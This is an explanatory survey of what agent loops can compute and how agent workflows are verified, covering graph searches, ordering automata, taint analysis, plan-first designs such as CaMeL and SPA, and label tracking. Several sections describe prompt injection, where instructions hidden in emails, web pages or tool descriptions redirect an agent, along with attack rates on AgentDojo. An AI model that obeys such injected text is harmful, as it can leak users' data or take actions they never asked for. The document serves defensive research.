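If a text doesn't fit in a model's context window, software must decide which part the model reads next. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) argues that this choice has more effect than the transformer on what the whole system can compute. The paper compares several methods of choosing for a transformer with a fixed window and fixed precision.

| Method | What the system can compute |
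|---|---|
| Replace earlier text with a short summary | At most what a finite automaton can |
| Read from the front of the text, add one token at the end, and drop the first token | What a computer with memory proportional to the input's length can |
| The same, but sometimes add two tokens | Anything a computer can |
| Let the model read and write an external memory | Anything a computer can |

With summaries, the system can't even check whether two texts of arbitrary length are identical, because a summary of fixed size can't record every difference that might matter. With the second method, the text never grows, so the system has finitely many states for any one input, and an algorithm can decide whether it stops on that input. But no algorithm can always decide whether *some* input makes the system answer "yes", because such a system can check a record of another program's run, much like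 the transformers that check tilings, and accept only a record in which the program halts.

In the third method, the text can grow, so the memory has no limit. Schuurmans and colleagues tested this method on Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. They translated a small universal Turing machine, which can run any program, into 2,027 rules, each giving the one or two symbols to add after reading a particular pair of symbols. With a single fixed prompt and no random choices, the model applied every rule correctly. This finite test shows that the model carries out each step as intended, but not whether a long run will stop. An algorithm that could always determine whether the model in its loop will stop would solve the halting problem.

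Many papers describe transformers themselves as *Turing-complete*, meaning that they can compute anything a computer can. Cui and colleagues object that these proofs usually let the window or the precision grow with the text, so they describe a family of ever larger models rather than a single model that someone could deploy. For example, *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the precision and the number of trained constants fixed but needs a window that grows. Fixed precision therefore gives a system a finite number of states only if the window and any other memory are limited too. If the precision may grow, it can grow very slowly. In the constructions of *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), it grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps, so squaring the number of steps adds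 only a constant number of bits.

### External memory and learned stopping

Schuurmans connected a language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to a memory that stores pieces of text under names. In each round, a short program takes the next prompt from the memory, fills in any stored values it refers to, and passes it to the model. The program then saves any assignments in the model's answer, such as `op="halt"`, to the memory. The loop ends only when the next instruction is "halt".

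Schuurmans used this loop to simulate the same universal Turing machine, which has 15 states and two symbols. The model therefore receives at most 30 different prompts, and checking its answer to each is enough to verify the simulation. Each call is easy to analyse, and the undecidability comes entirely from the loop and the unlimited memory.

The result depends partly on the program around the model. In their later paper, Schuurmans and colleagues write that the program's text-matching rules do some of the computation, so they tried to do without them. Cui and colleagues note that if the surrounding software can run Python, for example, the system is Turing-complete whatever the model does. Many AI agents can run code, so replacing an agent's model with a simpler one would not make its loop decidable.

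Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, analyse agents that also have a learned stopping rule. One transformer reads the memory and decides whether to stop. If it continues, a second transformer carries out the next step, and a simple tool writes the result to the memory. They prove that for every Turing machine there is an agent of this kind that gives the same results, even though both transformers have fixed precision. If the machine takes t steps, the agent decides at most t + 1 times whether to stop. But they also prove that a single transformer with fixed precision can't evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its intermediate steps. In long texts, rounding makes the position information repeat and turns very small attention weights into zero.

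The proof uses weights constructed by hand, and trained models are less reliable. Qiao and colleagues tested three models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. With GLM4.5-air, the agent got 216 wrong, compared with 352 when the model had to answer in a single response. Of the 216 failures, 126 were mathematical errors, and in the other 90 the output was cut off or had an invalid format. Limiting the number of rounds would guarantee that the agent stops, but possibly before it has finished the calculation.

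## What can be checked exactly on an agent's workflow graph?

Many developers confine an agent to a workflow graph of permitted steps. A program can answer many questions about this graph exactly, because the graph has finitely many steps and the simplest checks ignore everything the agent reads, writes or remembers. No algorithm can decide, for every agent with unlimited memory, whether it will stop.

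*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system in which a language model selects and orders *tool calls*, smaller tasks or a robot's actions. In a tool call, the model writes the name of a program and its inputs, and the surrounding software runs that program, for example to send an email. A *workflow graph* limits the order of an agent's steps. Its nodes are the steps, such as a call to a language model, a tool call or a human approval, and its edges are the transitions that the developer allows. If several edges leave a step, a router may choose between them. LangChain's *Graph API* documentation for LangGraph, a popular framework, explains that nodes and edges are ordinary functions that can call a language model or run other code. The graph therefore usually doesn't determine which of the allowed steps the agent will take next.

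### Four checks on an email workflow

Suppose a language model classifies an incoming email and drafts a reply. A person reviews the draft and approves it or asks for changes. If the person asks for changes, a model revises the text, and a tool then sends it.

```
start    -> classify
classify -> draft
draft    -> review
review   -> send, revise
revise   -> send
send     -> end
```

To find which steps can run, a program marks `start`, then repeatedly marks every step that an edge from a marked step leads to, until it finds nothing new. Any step left unmarked could never run. Here the search marks all seven steps.

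A *dead end* is a step other than `end` with no outgoing edge. If the developer forgot the edge from `revise` to `send`, the agent would revise the reply and then silently stop. A cycle without an exit is harder to see, because every step in it has an outgoing edge. To find one, the program also searches backwards from `end`. If the forward search marks a step and the backward search doesn't, a run can enter that step but can't reach `end` from it.

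The program can also check that every path to `send` goes through a human reviewer. It deletes `review` from the graph and repeats the forward search. The search now gets no further than `draft`, so no path reaches `send` without going through the reviewer.

Each search examines each node and edge at most once, so its running time is linear in the size of the graph. The answers are exact for the graph because a search finds a path if and only if one exists.

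The email workflow passes all four checks but still has a fault. If the reviewer asks for changes, the agent sends a revised text that nobody has reviewed.

### An ordering rule as an automaton

To find this fault, the program needs a rule that every `draft` or `revise` step must have a `review` step later in the run. A finite automaton with two states, *clear* and *waiting*, can represent this rule. It starts in the clear state. The steps `draft` and `revise` switch it to waiting, `review` switches it back to clear, and other steps leave it unchanged. A run breaks the rule if it ends in the waiting state.

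The program then searches the graph and the automaton together. It marks pairs of a step and the automaton's state after that step, rather than steps alone.

```
(start, clear)  -> (classify, clear) -> (draft, waiting) -> (review, clear)
(review, clear) -> (send, clear)     -> (end, clear)
(review, clear) -> (revise, waiting) -> (send, waiting) -> (end, waiting)
```

The pair (end, waiting) breaks the rule, and following the arrows back to `start` gives a run that breaks it. The developer can repair the workflow by replacing the edge from `revise` to `send` with one from `revise` to `review`. The search then finds only seven pairs, and `end` occurs only with the clear state. The reviewer can now ask for changes any number of times, so the graph contains infinitely many paths, but the seven pairs cover all of them.

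With seven steps and two states, there are at most 14 pairs. For a fixed rule, the search therefore remains linear in the size of the graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a tool of the same name. One of the tool's rules requires an agent that fetches personal data to anonymise it within three steps, which takes an automaton with five states. Combining two rules multiplies their numbers of states.

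The exact definition of a rule determines which faulty runs it catches. In Agentproof's published definition of "b follows a", the automaton reports a violation only if a second a occurs before any b. It would accept the faulty email run, because a review separates the draft from the revision and no more drafting follows. The two-state automaton above would also accept a run that sends the email and has someone review it afterwards. To exclude this, a developer must make `send` a violation whenever the automaton is waiting.

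### What Agentproof found

General-purpose verification tools could already perform these checks, but someone had to describe the workflow in the tool's own language. Describing an eight-node email workflow took about 60 lines. Agentproof instead extracts the graph automatically from workflows written in any of four frameworks.

Xavier and colleagues tested it on 18 workflows that they had written themselves, deliberately including typical mistakes. Five had structural defects:

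- Two had dead ends.
- One, a group of brainstorming agents that took turns forever, had an exit that no path reached.
- One had a router with incorrectly labelled edges.
- One had a tool step that declared no tools.

Ten of the 18 workflows had no human approval step. The researchers acknowledge that some of these carry so little risk that they may not need one. By default, Agentproof checks only that the graph contains a human step somewhere. A stronger, optional check requires every path to a sensitive tool to pass through a human step.

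These numbers measure whether the tool finds defects its developers planted, so they don't indicate how common such defects are. A more informative test used 15 ordering rules to compare the graph search with ten random simulated runs of each workflow. For two common kinds of rule, the graph search found every violation that occurred in the runs, plus one that the runs had missed, a draft without a review.

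The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, while the largest of the 18 workflows had only 12. Above 1,000 nodes, the running time grew faster than the graph because two of the checks scanned the edges inefficiently. A more efficient implementation could run the checks in linear time.

### Parallel steps and workflow nets

The searches above treat a run as a single path, but LangGraph can run several steps at once. Suppose a router sends a contract to either the legal or the finance department, and the next step waits until both have replied. The graph has a path to `end` and no dead ends, but every run gets stuck.

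Researchers in business process management have studied such mistakes since the 1990s with *workflow nets*. A workflow net contains *places*, which hold markers called tokens (unrelated to text tokens), and *transitions*, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. A run starts with one token in the initial place. In the contract example, the router puts a token in only one department's place, but the next transition needs a token from every department's place.

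A net is *sound* if, whatever has happened so far, it can still reach the state with a single token in the final place and none elsewhere. The best-known version, classical soundness, also requires that every transition can occur in at least one run. *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt, 2022) proved that deciding classical soundness is EXPSPACE-complete, settling a question that had been open for about two decades. But a program can check classical soundness in polynomial time for *free-choice* nets, where, roughly, the options at a choice don't depend on what parallel branches are doing.

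Soundness is undecidable for workflow nets that allow cancellation. A *reset* models cancellation by removing all the tokens from a place at once, as when a customer withdraws an order and the company abandons all the work in progress. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (2025) shows that generalised soundness, which requires a net to work with any number of starting tokens, is undecidable for nets with resets. Earlier work had already shown this for the other existing versions of soundness.

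### Bugs that the edges don't show

Even a sound graph can have bugs that depend on what its steps do. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies 783 of 861 issue reports from 13 frameworks as *workflow bugs*, defects in how a developer has connected the steps. About a quarter of these bugs were visible in the nodes and edges alone. The rest depended on details such as which inputs a step requires or which tools it may use.

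For example, a sample workflow in an NVIDIA toolkit split a batch of work among parallel steps, and each step wrote its summary to the same shared variable. By default, LangGraph replaces a variable's old value with the new one. To keep all the summaries, the developer has to attach a *reducer*, a rule for combining values, such as adding each one to a list. Without it, one summary could overwrite another, or the run could crash. Adding the reducer fixes the workflow without changing its nodes or edges.

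Chen and colleagues' analyser, APSIS, adds such details to the graph as labels. Its 12 detectors each look for a particular pattern of nodes, edges and labels. One reports a bug if two steps that might run at the same time both write to a shared variable with no reducer.

The researchers tested APSIS on 135 buggy workflows and the 135 repaired versions.

| Method | Bugs found | Repaired versions flagged |
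|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own checks | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general code analyser | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL, extended to read workflow graphs | 17% | 6% |
| Three language models, tested separately | 77% to 88% | 49% to 67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

Without its behavioural patterns, APSIS found only 50% of the bugs. The language models were good at noticing that something was wrong, but identified the correct category for only 39% to 44% of the bugs.

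APSIS's *precision*, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 91% on a test in which half the workflows were buggy. If only one workflow in ten had a bug and the other rates stayed the same, the precision would be about 54%. The test included only bugs that leave a trace in the workflow's static description, so the 84% doesn't cover bugs that appear only in what a model writes. APSIS also missed about 22 of the 135 bugs in the test, so a clean result doesn't prove that a workflow has no bugs.

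APSIS's results on existing software are more persuasive. In a search of more than 40 open-source projects, it found 36 previously unknown bugs. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. In one of the bugs, much as in the email workflow, the agent returned its final revision without passing it to the reviewer.

### The loop between analysis and verification

Chen and colleagues illustrate their rule for runaway loops with a research agent:

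```
research -> analyse
analyse  -> verify
verify   -> analyse
```

Each step looks reasonable, and LangGraph accepts the workflow. APSIS divides the graph into *strongly connected components*, the largest sets of steps in which every step can reach every other. `analyse` and `verify` form one such component. The rule reports a bug if a component contains a cycle but has no suitable exit. No edge leads from this component to an end point, so a run that enters the cycle can't finish.

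According to Chen and colleagues, a runaway loop between agents once cost $47,000 in a single run that should have cost less than $50 with a proper limit. Recent versions of LangGraph stop a run with an error after 10,007 rounds by default, but the loop above would still call `analyse` and `verify` about 5,000 times each before reaching that limit.

Adding an edge from `verify` to an end point gives the loop an exit, but the agent may never take it. If a language model chooses the next step, it could return to `analyse` every time. In APSIS, the definition of a suitable exit depends on the framework. In a visual workflow builder, for example, the loop must contain a special loop node. One of the 36 new bugs was a step that repeated itself until a language model set a flag, with no other limit.

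### Two routers, one condition

A graph search can also report runs that the agent can't perform. Suppose a company wants a person to approve every message to an outside recipient. The workflow checks whether the recipient is outside the company, once before drafting and again before delivery.

```
start   -> router1
router1 -> approve   (if the recipient is outside)
router1 -> draft     (if not)
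approve -> draft
draft   -> router2
router2 -> email     (if the recipient is outside)
router2 -> post      (if not)
email   -> end
post    -> end
```

This graph has four paths. One goes straight from `router1` to `draft` and later to `email`, so a check that every path to `email` passes through a human reports a violation. But if the recipient stays the same, both routers give the same answer, so only two of the four paths can occur, and the one that violates the check is not among them. Programmers call such a path *infeasible*. The check is exact for the drawn graph, but the graph over-approximates the agent because it includes paths the agent can't take.

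The search can avoid this false alarm by also recording whether the recipient is outside the company. This doubles the maximum number of pairs, and recording ten independent yes-or-no conditions would multiply it by 1,024. Alternatively, the developer can have the workflow check the recipient once and then use a separate branch for each kind of message. But if each router uses a language model to check whether the recipient is outside the company, the model may output "no" the first time and "yes" the second, so the path is feasible and the alarm is correct.

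Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many of Agentproof's alarms come from infeasible paths. Such paths are common in ordinary programs. *Computing Maximum Fixed Point Solutions over Feasible Paths in Data Flow Analyses* (2022) cites a finding that about 9% to 40% of conditional statements have a detectable connection with infeasible paths. That range may not apply to agents, whose routers often rely on a model's judgement instead of a fixed test.

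Some analyses include the branch conditions. Felli, Montali and Winkler (2022), in *Soundness of Data-Aware Processes with Arithmetic Conditions*, use general-purpose solvers to check the soundness of processes whose branches depend on arithmetic. However, *A Holistic Approach for Soundness Verification of Decision-Aware Process Models (extended version)* (2018) notes that soundness becomes undecidable, even with two variables, if conditions can require one whole number to be exactly one more than another. The two variables can then act as the counters of a two-counter machine.

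Because the graph over-approximates the agent's possible runs, finding no path to an unapproved email still proves that an agent following the graph can't send one. But a path to `end` may be infeasible, so finding one doesn't prove that the agent can finish.

### When the drawn graph is wrong

These results hold only if the extracted graph matches the workflow that runs. Agentproof recognises human steps in LangGraph by looking for "human" in the name. It would mistake a step called `manager_approval` for a call to a language model and might raise a false alarm. It could also mistake an automatic step called `humanize_text` for a human approval, which is more dangerous. Apart from this naming problem, the extraction was perfect on 27 test cases, but these were simplified examples, not code from real projects.

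Edges can be wrong as well. According to *add_conditional_edges*, LangChain's page on the function that adds routers, the drawn graph shows an edge from a router to every node unless the developer declares the router's possible destinations. In the email workflow, the graph would show an edge from an undeclared router after `classify` straight to `send`, even if the router's code never chose `send`.

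LangGraph also lets a step choose its successor by returning a `Command`. The developer can list the possible destinations in the code, and LangGraph draws an edge to each one. If the list is incomplete, a search of the drawn graph may miss a transition that can occur, so a proof based on that search that an agent never skips a review may be false.

When a step returns a `Command`, LangGraph still follows the step's ordinary edges too. Suppose `review` has a fixed edge to `send` but returns a `Command` to go to `revise` when the reviewer rejects a draft. LangGraph then runs both `send` and `revise`, so the agent sends the rejected draft while revising it. A search that treats the two edges as alternatives would not reveal this. APSIS has a pattern for detecting such double routes and found one in NVIDIA's toolkit.

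The graph may even change during a run. LangChain allows developers to add steps and change edges while a run is paused, for example while it waits for a person. The run then continues on the new graph. This can break a rule that both versions satisfy:

```
old:  draft -> check -> review -> send
new:  draft -> review -> check -> send
```

A review follows drafting in both versions. But a run that pauses just before `check` in the old version and resumes in the new one goes from `check` to `send` without a review. To rule this out, the developer would have to repeat the search on the new graph, starting from every paused step with the automaton in the state it had at the pause.

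### A contract for each step

A graph search can show that `draft` comes before `send`, but not that the draft contains a recipient's address. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each step a contract, which consists of *preconditions* that must be true before the step and *postconditions* that should be true after it. For example, the postconditions of `draft` might be that a text and an address exist, and `send` might require both. The paper uses Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, to verify that each step's preconditions follow from the postconditions of earlier steps.

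This method can find mistakes that are hard to see in a graph. In one workflow, a step was supposed to verify a software fix using evidence from earlier steps, but the developer had chosen a type of step that couldn't access the earlier conversation. Lean4Agent detected that the evidence would be missing.

The proofs assume that if a step's preconditions hold, the language model *can* produce a result that satisfies its postconditions. This assumption, called LLMExec, doesn't guarantee that the model always will. If each step in a 20-step workflow met its contract 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 would do so in about 82% of runs.

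The contracts may also contain errors, because a language model writes them from the developer's instructions. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 conditions by hand and found 36 mistakes (2.47%). Correcting them didn't change whether any of the 12 workflows passed. After a run, Lean4Agent can also check whether each step met its contract. Lean or an ordinary program can test precise conditions, such as whether an output has the required format, but another language model has to judge conditions that are stated only in natural language.

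To test whether the verification is useful in practice, the researchers compared three workflows that passed with three that failed for each of two benchmarks. Averaged over five language models, the passing workflows solved 58% of 50 difficult programming tasks, compared with 43% for the failing ones. On questions about AI papers, the averages were 37% and 28%. With so few workflows, some of the difference may come from other features of their design.

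## What can be proved when a model chooses each next action?

Many agents have no workflow graph worth checking. The language model reads the conversation so far, calls any available tool, reads the result and chooses again. With three tools, there are 3 possible sequences of one call, 9 of two calls and so on, so a run of one to ten calls can follow any of 3 + 9 + ... + 3^10 = 88,572 sequences. Suppose the tools read email, search the user's files and send email. Drawn as a graph, this agent is

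```
start        -> model
model        -> read_mail, search_files, send_mail, end
read_mail    -> model
search_files -> model
send_mail    -> model
```

When a model chooses each next action, a graph search still gives exact answers, but it shows only that every step can run, that every step can reach `end`, and that the tools can run in any order. To prove more, a developer can examine what the tools do, follow the data that pass through the model, or restrict the model's choices.

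### What the tool set rules out

Some proofs need only the list of tools. The agent above can't make a payment because the surrounding software runs only the tools on the list, and none of them makes payments. If the software also stops the run after ten calls, and each call to `send_mail` sends one message, the agent sends at most ten messages. If the developer removes `send_mail` and no other tool can transmit anything, the agent's tools can't leak the user's files. These results hold for every model and every email in the inbox.

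However, a tool that seems only to read information may also send it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, note that a web search can have effects visible to outsiders, such as a change in a website's visitor statistics. If the model runs on another company's server, every prompt also leaves the user's computer.

A tool's description may also be incomplete. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a file-writing tool whose description doesn't mention that it also reports to a metrics module how much it writes. They therefore propose analysing the tool's code. A static analysis can find every place where the code might write a file or open a network connection. If it finds no place where the code might open a connection, this proves that the tool never uses the network.

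Static analysis alone can't prove that a tool writes only inside the project folder if the model supplies the file path during the run. An analysis that covers all possible paths would have to reject the tool, even if the agent never misused it. Adam and colleagues solve this by having the tool's developer wrap each write in a small sandbox that checks the actual path. The static analysis then verifies that every write goes through a sandbox and that no code alters the sandbox's settings. The researchers have tried this on one real tool server so far.

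### When any input can lead to any action

An analysis that tracks data through an agent needs an assumption about how the model's output depends on the text it has read, because no practical method computes this dependence exactly for a large language model. The simplest sound assumption is that any text the model has read can affect any later call and any of that call's inputs.

This matters because of *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions hidden in an email or web page as though the user had given them. *Taint analysis* marks data from untrusted sources as tainted and tracks it to places where it could do harm. If the model links every input to every action, one untrusted email taints everything after it. The analysis then flags any run that reads email before sending some, including one where the user asked for a summary of today's newsletters.

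For a model that samples tokens, such an alarm can even be literally correct, because softmax alone gives every token a nonzero probability in exact arithmetic. But the alarm doesn't indicate whether the chance of a harmful call is one in ten or one in 10^50.

*Static taint analysis for LLM agents*, a post by DeepClause's developer, describes an analyser for agents written in a small logic language. The language is so simple that the analyser needs only about 200 lines of code. The analyser treats user messages and model outputs as tainted and reports a critical problem if they reach a tool that executes code. It therefore always reports a critical problem for a coding assistant that runs the code it writes, even though that is the assistant's job. It also examines each clause separately, so it can miss a flow that passes through several clauses.

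### Recovering the links from source code

In ordinary agent software, finding out which agent can use which tool takes some work. Suppose a research agent can search the web and hand over to a second agent, which can send email. In the source code, these links are entries in lists, such as `tools=[send_email]`. The framework turns them into actions during the run, so an analyser that looks for ordinary function calls will miss them.

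*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that recognises 143 such constructs in five frameworks. AgentFlow builds a graph whose nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and control policies, such as a required human approval. Its edges show which parts belong together, where control can pass and where data can flow. In the example, the graph has a path from the research agent to the second agent, and from there through an approval to the email tool. It also shows that the two agents share a memory, so text that one stores can reach the other.

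AgentFlow reports a risk if text from a prompt can reach an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the agent's text can become part of that tool's input. It found 4,357 such cases in 238 of 5,399 Python projects (4.4%). In 129 of those 238 projects, the sensitive tool could send data externally.

The researchers inspected the source code behind 100 of the reports and judged that 73 were real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path existed but the tool wasn't dangerous enough to count. Seven of these tools could only read from a database, and five were restricted calculators. More precise descriptions of the tools would remove most of the false alarms. The 73% measures how often a reported dangerous path exists, not how often a model would follow it.

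Wang and colleagues also inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but for which AgentFlow had reported no risk, and found that it had missed a risk in nine of them. Some of these nine attached their tools during the run, and others used custom code that AgentFlow didn't recognise. The graph is designed to over-approximate what an agent can do, but it covers only the constructs that AgentFlow recognises, so a clean result doesn't prove that an agent has no risk.

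### Loops without a limit

When the model chooses each action, it usually also determines when the run ends. No algorithm can always decide whether such a loop will stop, but a program can look for loops that have no fixed limit. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this, IAL-Scan. IAL-Scan translates code from eight frameworks into a graph and finds the strongly connected components, as APSIS does for workflow graphs. It then checks whether a limit covers each cycle that makes costly calls or keeps adding text to the conversation.

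A loop with an exit condition can still run without limit. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, the code called the model again whenever its answer was empty, each time adding a message that asked for a real output. A usable answer would end the loop, but nothing limited the number of attempts. The total number of turns is also unlimited if only an inner loop has a limit, as when an agent may take five turns per attempt but an outer loop repeats the attempts until a second model approves the result.

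The static analysis found 340 candidates in 6,549 Python repositories. A language model then examined an extract of the code for each one and discarded those that looked harmless, which left 74. Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. Without the language model, the precision would have been 20%, because 272 of the 340 candidates were false alarms.

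The language model's filtering is less dependable than the rest of the method. The static analysis produced the same 340 candidates in each of three runs, but only 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases remained after filtering. With a smaller model as the filter, 41 remained.

All six false alarms were real loops with a limit that IAL-Scan had failed to recognise, such as a framework's default of three rounds. Hou and colleagues also checked the alerts of two other methods and found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. This count excludes any loops that all three methods missed. A confirmed case means that the code contains no effective limit, not that the agent has ever run forever.

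### Writing the plan before reading the data

A different approach is to restore fixed control flow. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL, in which a model writes a complete program from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data. For the request "Email Dana the amount due on the latest Acme invoice", the program might be

```
invoice = find_latest("Acme invoice")
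amount  = extract(invoice, "amount due")
dana    = look_up_contact("Dana")
send_mail(dana, amount)
```

An ordinary interpreter runs the program. The `extract` step uses a second model, which reads the invoice but has no tools. The model that wrote the program never receives the invoice. Whatever the invoice contains, the run can only make these calls in this order, so there is one possible sequence instead of 88,572. If the program contained a branch that depended on the invoice, there would be two possible sequences, both written in advance.

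Fixed control flow doesn't protect the values the program passes along. An invoice can't add a step, but it still determines the amount. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and its interpreter checks these records against a policy before each tool call. For example, a policy might allow `send_mail` only if the address comes from the user's contacts.

The guarantee is that untrusted data can't change the program and that no call runs with values its policy forbids. This assumes that the user's request is honest, the interpreter is correct and the tools behave as described. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that the guarantee also depends on correct and complete policies, which someone has to write for each tool. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes, such as a program that selects the wrong invoice.

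The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, a collection of 97 tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking software, with attacks hidden in the data the tools return. In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

### Checking the plan before it runs

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, also writes the plan first, but it checks the flow of data before the first tool runs. A plan can contain only six kinds of steps: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, asking a model without tools to process text, displaying something, branching, and repeating steps for each item in a collection. It cannot contain `while` loops or calculations inside a tool's inputs. As in a static control program, these restrictions make the dependences explicit in the text.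 They also ensure that every plan finishes if each of its calls finishes.

Each value has a *confidentiality* label for how secret it is and an *integrity* label for how far it can be trusted. A result takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity of anything it depends on, so combining a private, trusted report with a public, untrusted web page gives a private, untrusted result. Each tool has a maximum confidentiality and a minimum integrity for the values it may receive.

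Steps inside a branch also inherit the labels of its condition. If an untrusted email determines whether a payment goes ahead, the payment depends on untrusted data even when the amount and the recipient come from the user. Both sides of the branch have to pass the check, because the checker can't determine in advance which will run. A summary keeps the labels of its source, so a model's summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

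This *information-flow control* proves that a plan respects the labels, but it rejects many useful plans. In the invoice example, the amount is untrusted because it comes from the invoice. If `send_mail` requires trusted inputs, the checker rejects the plan, even though the plan does exactly what the user asked.

Girrens and Wang measured this drawback on AgentDojo. In two of their four versions, the planner also did not see the installed tools' descriptions, which could themselves contain malicious instructions.

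| Version of SPA | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan first | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Plan first, labels checked | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Tool descriptions hidden | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Tool descriptions hidden, labels checked | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Writing the plan first stopped all but four of 949 attacks. Checking the labels stopped those four too, but cut the share of completed tasks by 24 percentage points. About 53% of the runs ended because the checker rejected the plan. When the tool descriptions were hidden, about three quarters of the runs failed because the software couldn't match the tools the planner made up to the installed ones.

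These figures come from one small model, gpt-5.4-nano, and one type of attack, so they don't measure how many tasks agents lose to such checks in general. Girrens and Wang suggest that separate labels for the parts of a document, or separate requirements for each input of a tool, could recover some of the lost tasks.

SPA also covers agents that remember results between requests. It stores each result with its labels and shows later planners only a description of it. Malicious text from Monday therefore can't influence Tuesday's plan, and it is still labelled untrusted when Tuesday's plan retrieves it. On AgentDojo tasks split into several requests, the label checks reduced the share completed from 62.5% to 35.3%.

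### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

Some tasks can't be planned without reading the data. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final answer would be right whatever the data contain. Their counterexample is "complete the tasks due today in my TODO app", where the tools needed depend on what is on the list. A plan can include a branch for each case the planner foresees, but those branches can't cover everything a to-do list might contain.

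The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, because a plan must allow for windows and messages that may appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the plan-first design to such agents. On AgentDojo, an average plan had 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. A simple version for computer use needed 19.8 calls and 11.3 branches, and one that checked the screen before and after each action needed 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches. These plans are still fixed graphs that a program can analyse, but the agent can't write a new plan if the screen shows something that no branch covers.

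### Labels that change during the run

An agent can also keep choosing its next action while the software limits its options based on what the model has read. The simplest rule would block `send_mail` once the model has read an email. This rule is a two-state automaton, like those for workflow graphs, and it allows 11,263 of the 88,572 sequences. The proof that the model never calls `send_mail` after reading an email holds whichever of these sequences it chooses.

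Costa and colleagues' planner, FIDES, is less strict. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES can store it in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. Because the text stays out of the conversation, the conversation keeps its trusted label and the model can still call other tools. It can also forward the text by passing the variable to `send_mail`, if the policy allows this. If the next step depends on what the text says, a second model without tools can answer a question about it in a fixed format, such as "yes" or "no", which leaves little room for hidden instructions.

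With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policies enforced, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policy checks turned off, it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner, which shows that hiding text in variables reduces task completion. Costa and colleagues prove which properties this kind of tracking can enforce. One is *explicit secrecy*, which covers secrets that a program copies or computes with, but not everything an observer could infer from which branch the program took.

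Some agents write code instead of requesting one tool call at a time, and a type system can then do part of the checking before the code runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) presents a system in which a special type marks computations that obey information-flow policies. A library tracks who may see the data and which sources have influenced it. In this system, a model that reads untrusted data can call tools, which CaMeL doesn't allow. Once the model has read a page from an unknown website, its label records that source and restricts which calls it may still make.

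### Checking the run as it happens

Other methods let the model follow any plan and analyse the run so far before each tool call. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns the record of a run into a graph of prompts, tool calls, inputs and results. A type system then assigns security labels to the nodes and checks whether the next call would violate a policy. The graph contains only what has happened, so the analysis needn't consider 88,572 possible runs.

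But the record doesn't show why the model chose a call. If the model has read a user's request and a web page, either could have led to its next call. AgentArmor has to infer these dependences. If it links a call to everything the model has read, it raises the same false alarms as before, and if it misses an influence, it may allow a harmful call. On AgentDojo, AgentArmor reduced the success rate of attacks to 3% on average, while the share of completed tasks fell by about one percentage point. The small drop in completed tasks makes it attractive, but its inferred graph doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that a plan fixed in advance does.

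More generally, Adam and colleagues point out that the same combination of tools can be safe in one context and harmful in another. In their example, a user asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later asks it to publish the project. The file contains a private key, so publishing the project reveals it. They observed that this can happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku. Nobody attacked the agent, and each step did what the user had asked. A fixed rule against publishing copied files would block much ordinary work, and Adam and colleagues expect users to switch off such restrictions quickly.

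Labels can distinguish the two cases only if the file is already labelled secret. The proof then shows that no labelled secret leaves, but someone still has to make sure every secret is labelled.

Whether an action is allowed can also depend on how the agent computed a result. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, gives the example of an agent that fills in a table of tax-deductible expenses from a table of receipts. US law lets taxpayers deduct only 50% of the cost of a meal. Blocking access to the receipts doesn't help, because the agent needs to read all of them. A filter that inspects the tool call can't generally determine which receipt produced which expense.

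DAPLab's software rewrites the agent's database query so that the database checks each new expense against the receipt it came from and removes any that break the rule. This works because a database query has a precise meaning even when a language model wrote it. In one test, the check increased the running time from 100 to 100.11 milliseconds. DAPLab also asked two leading language models to judge whether queries broke the meal rule. Half of the queries did, so rejecting all of them would have been right 50% of the time, and neither model did better than that.

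The database check covers one query at a time. If the agent first copies the receipts into a temporary table and then fills in the expenses from there, enforcing the rule would require tracking the data through both queries, which DAPLab lists as future work.
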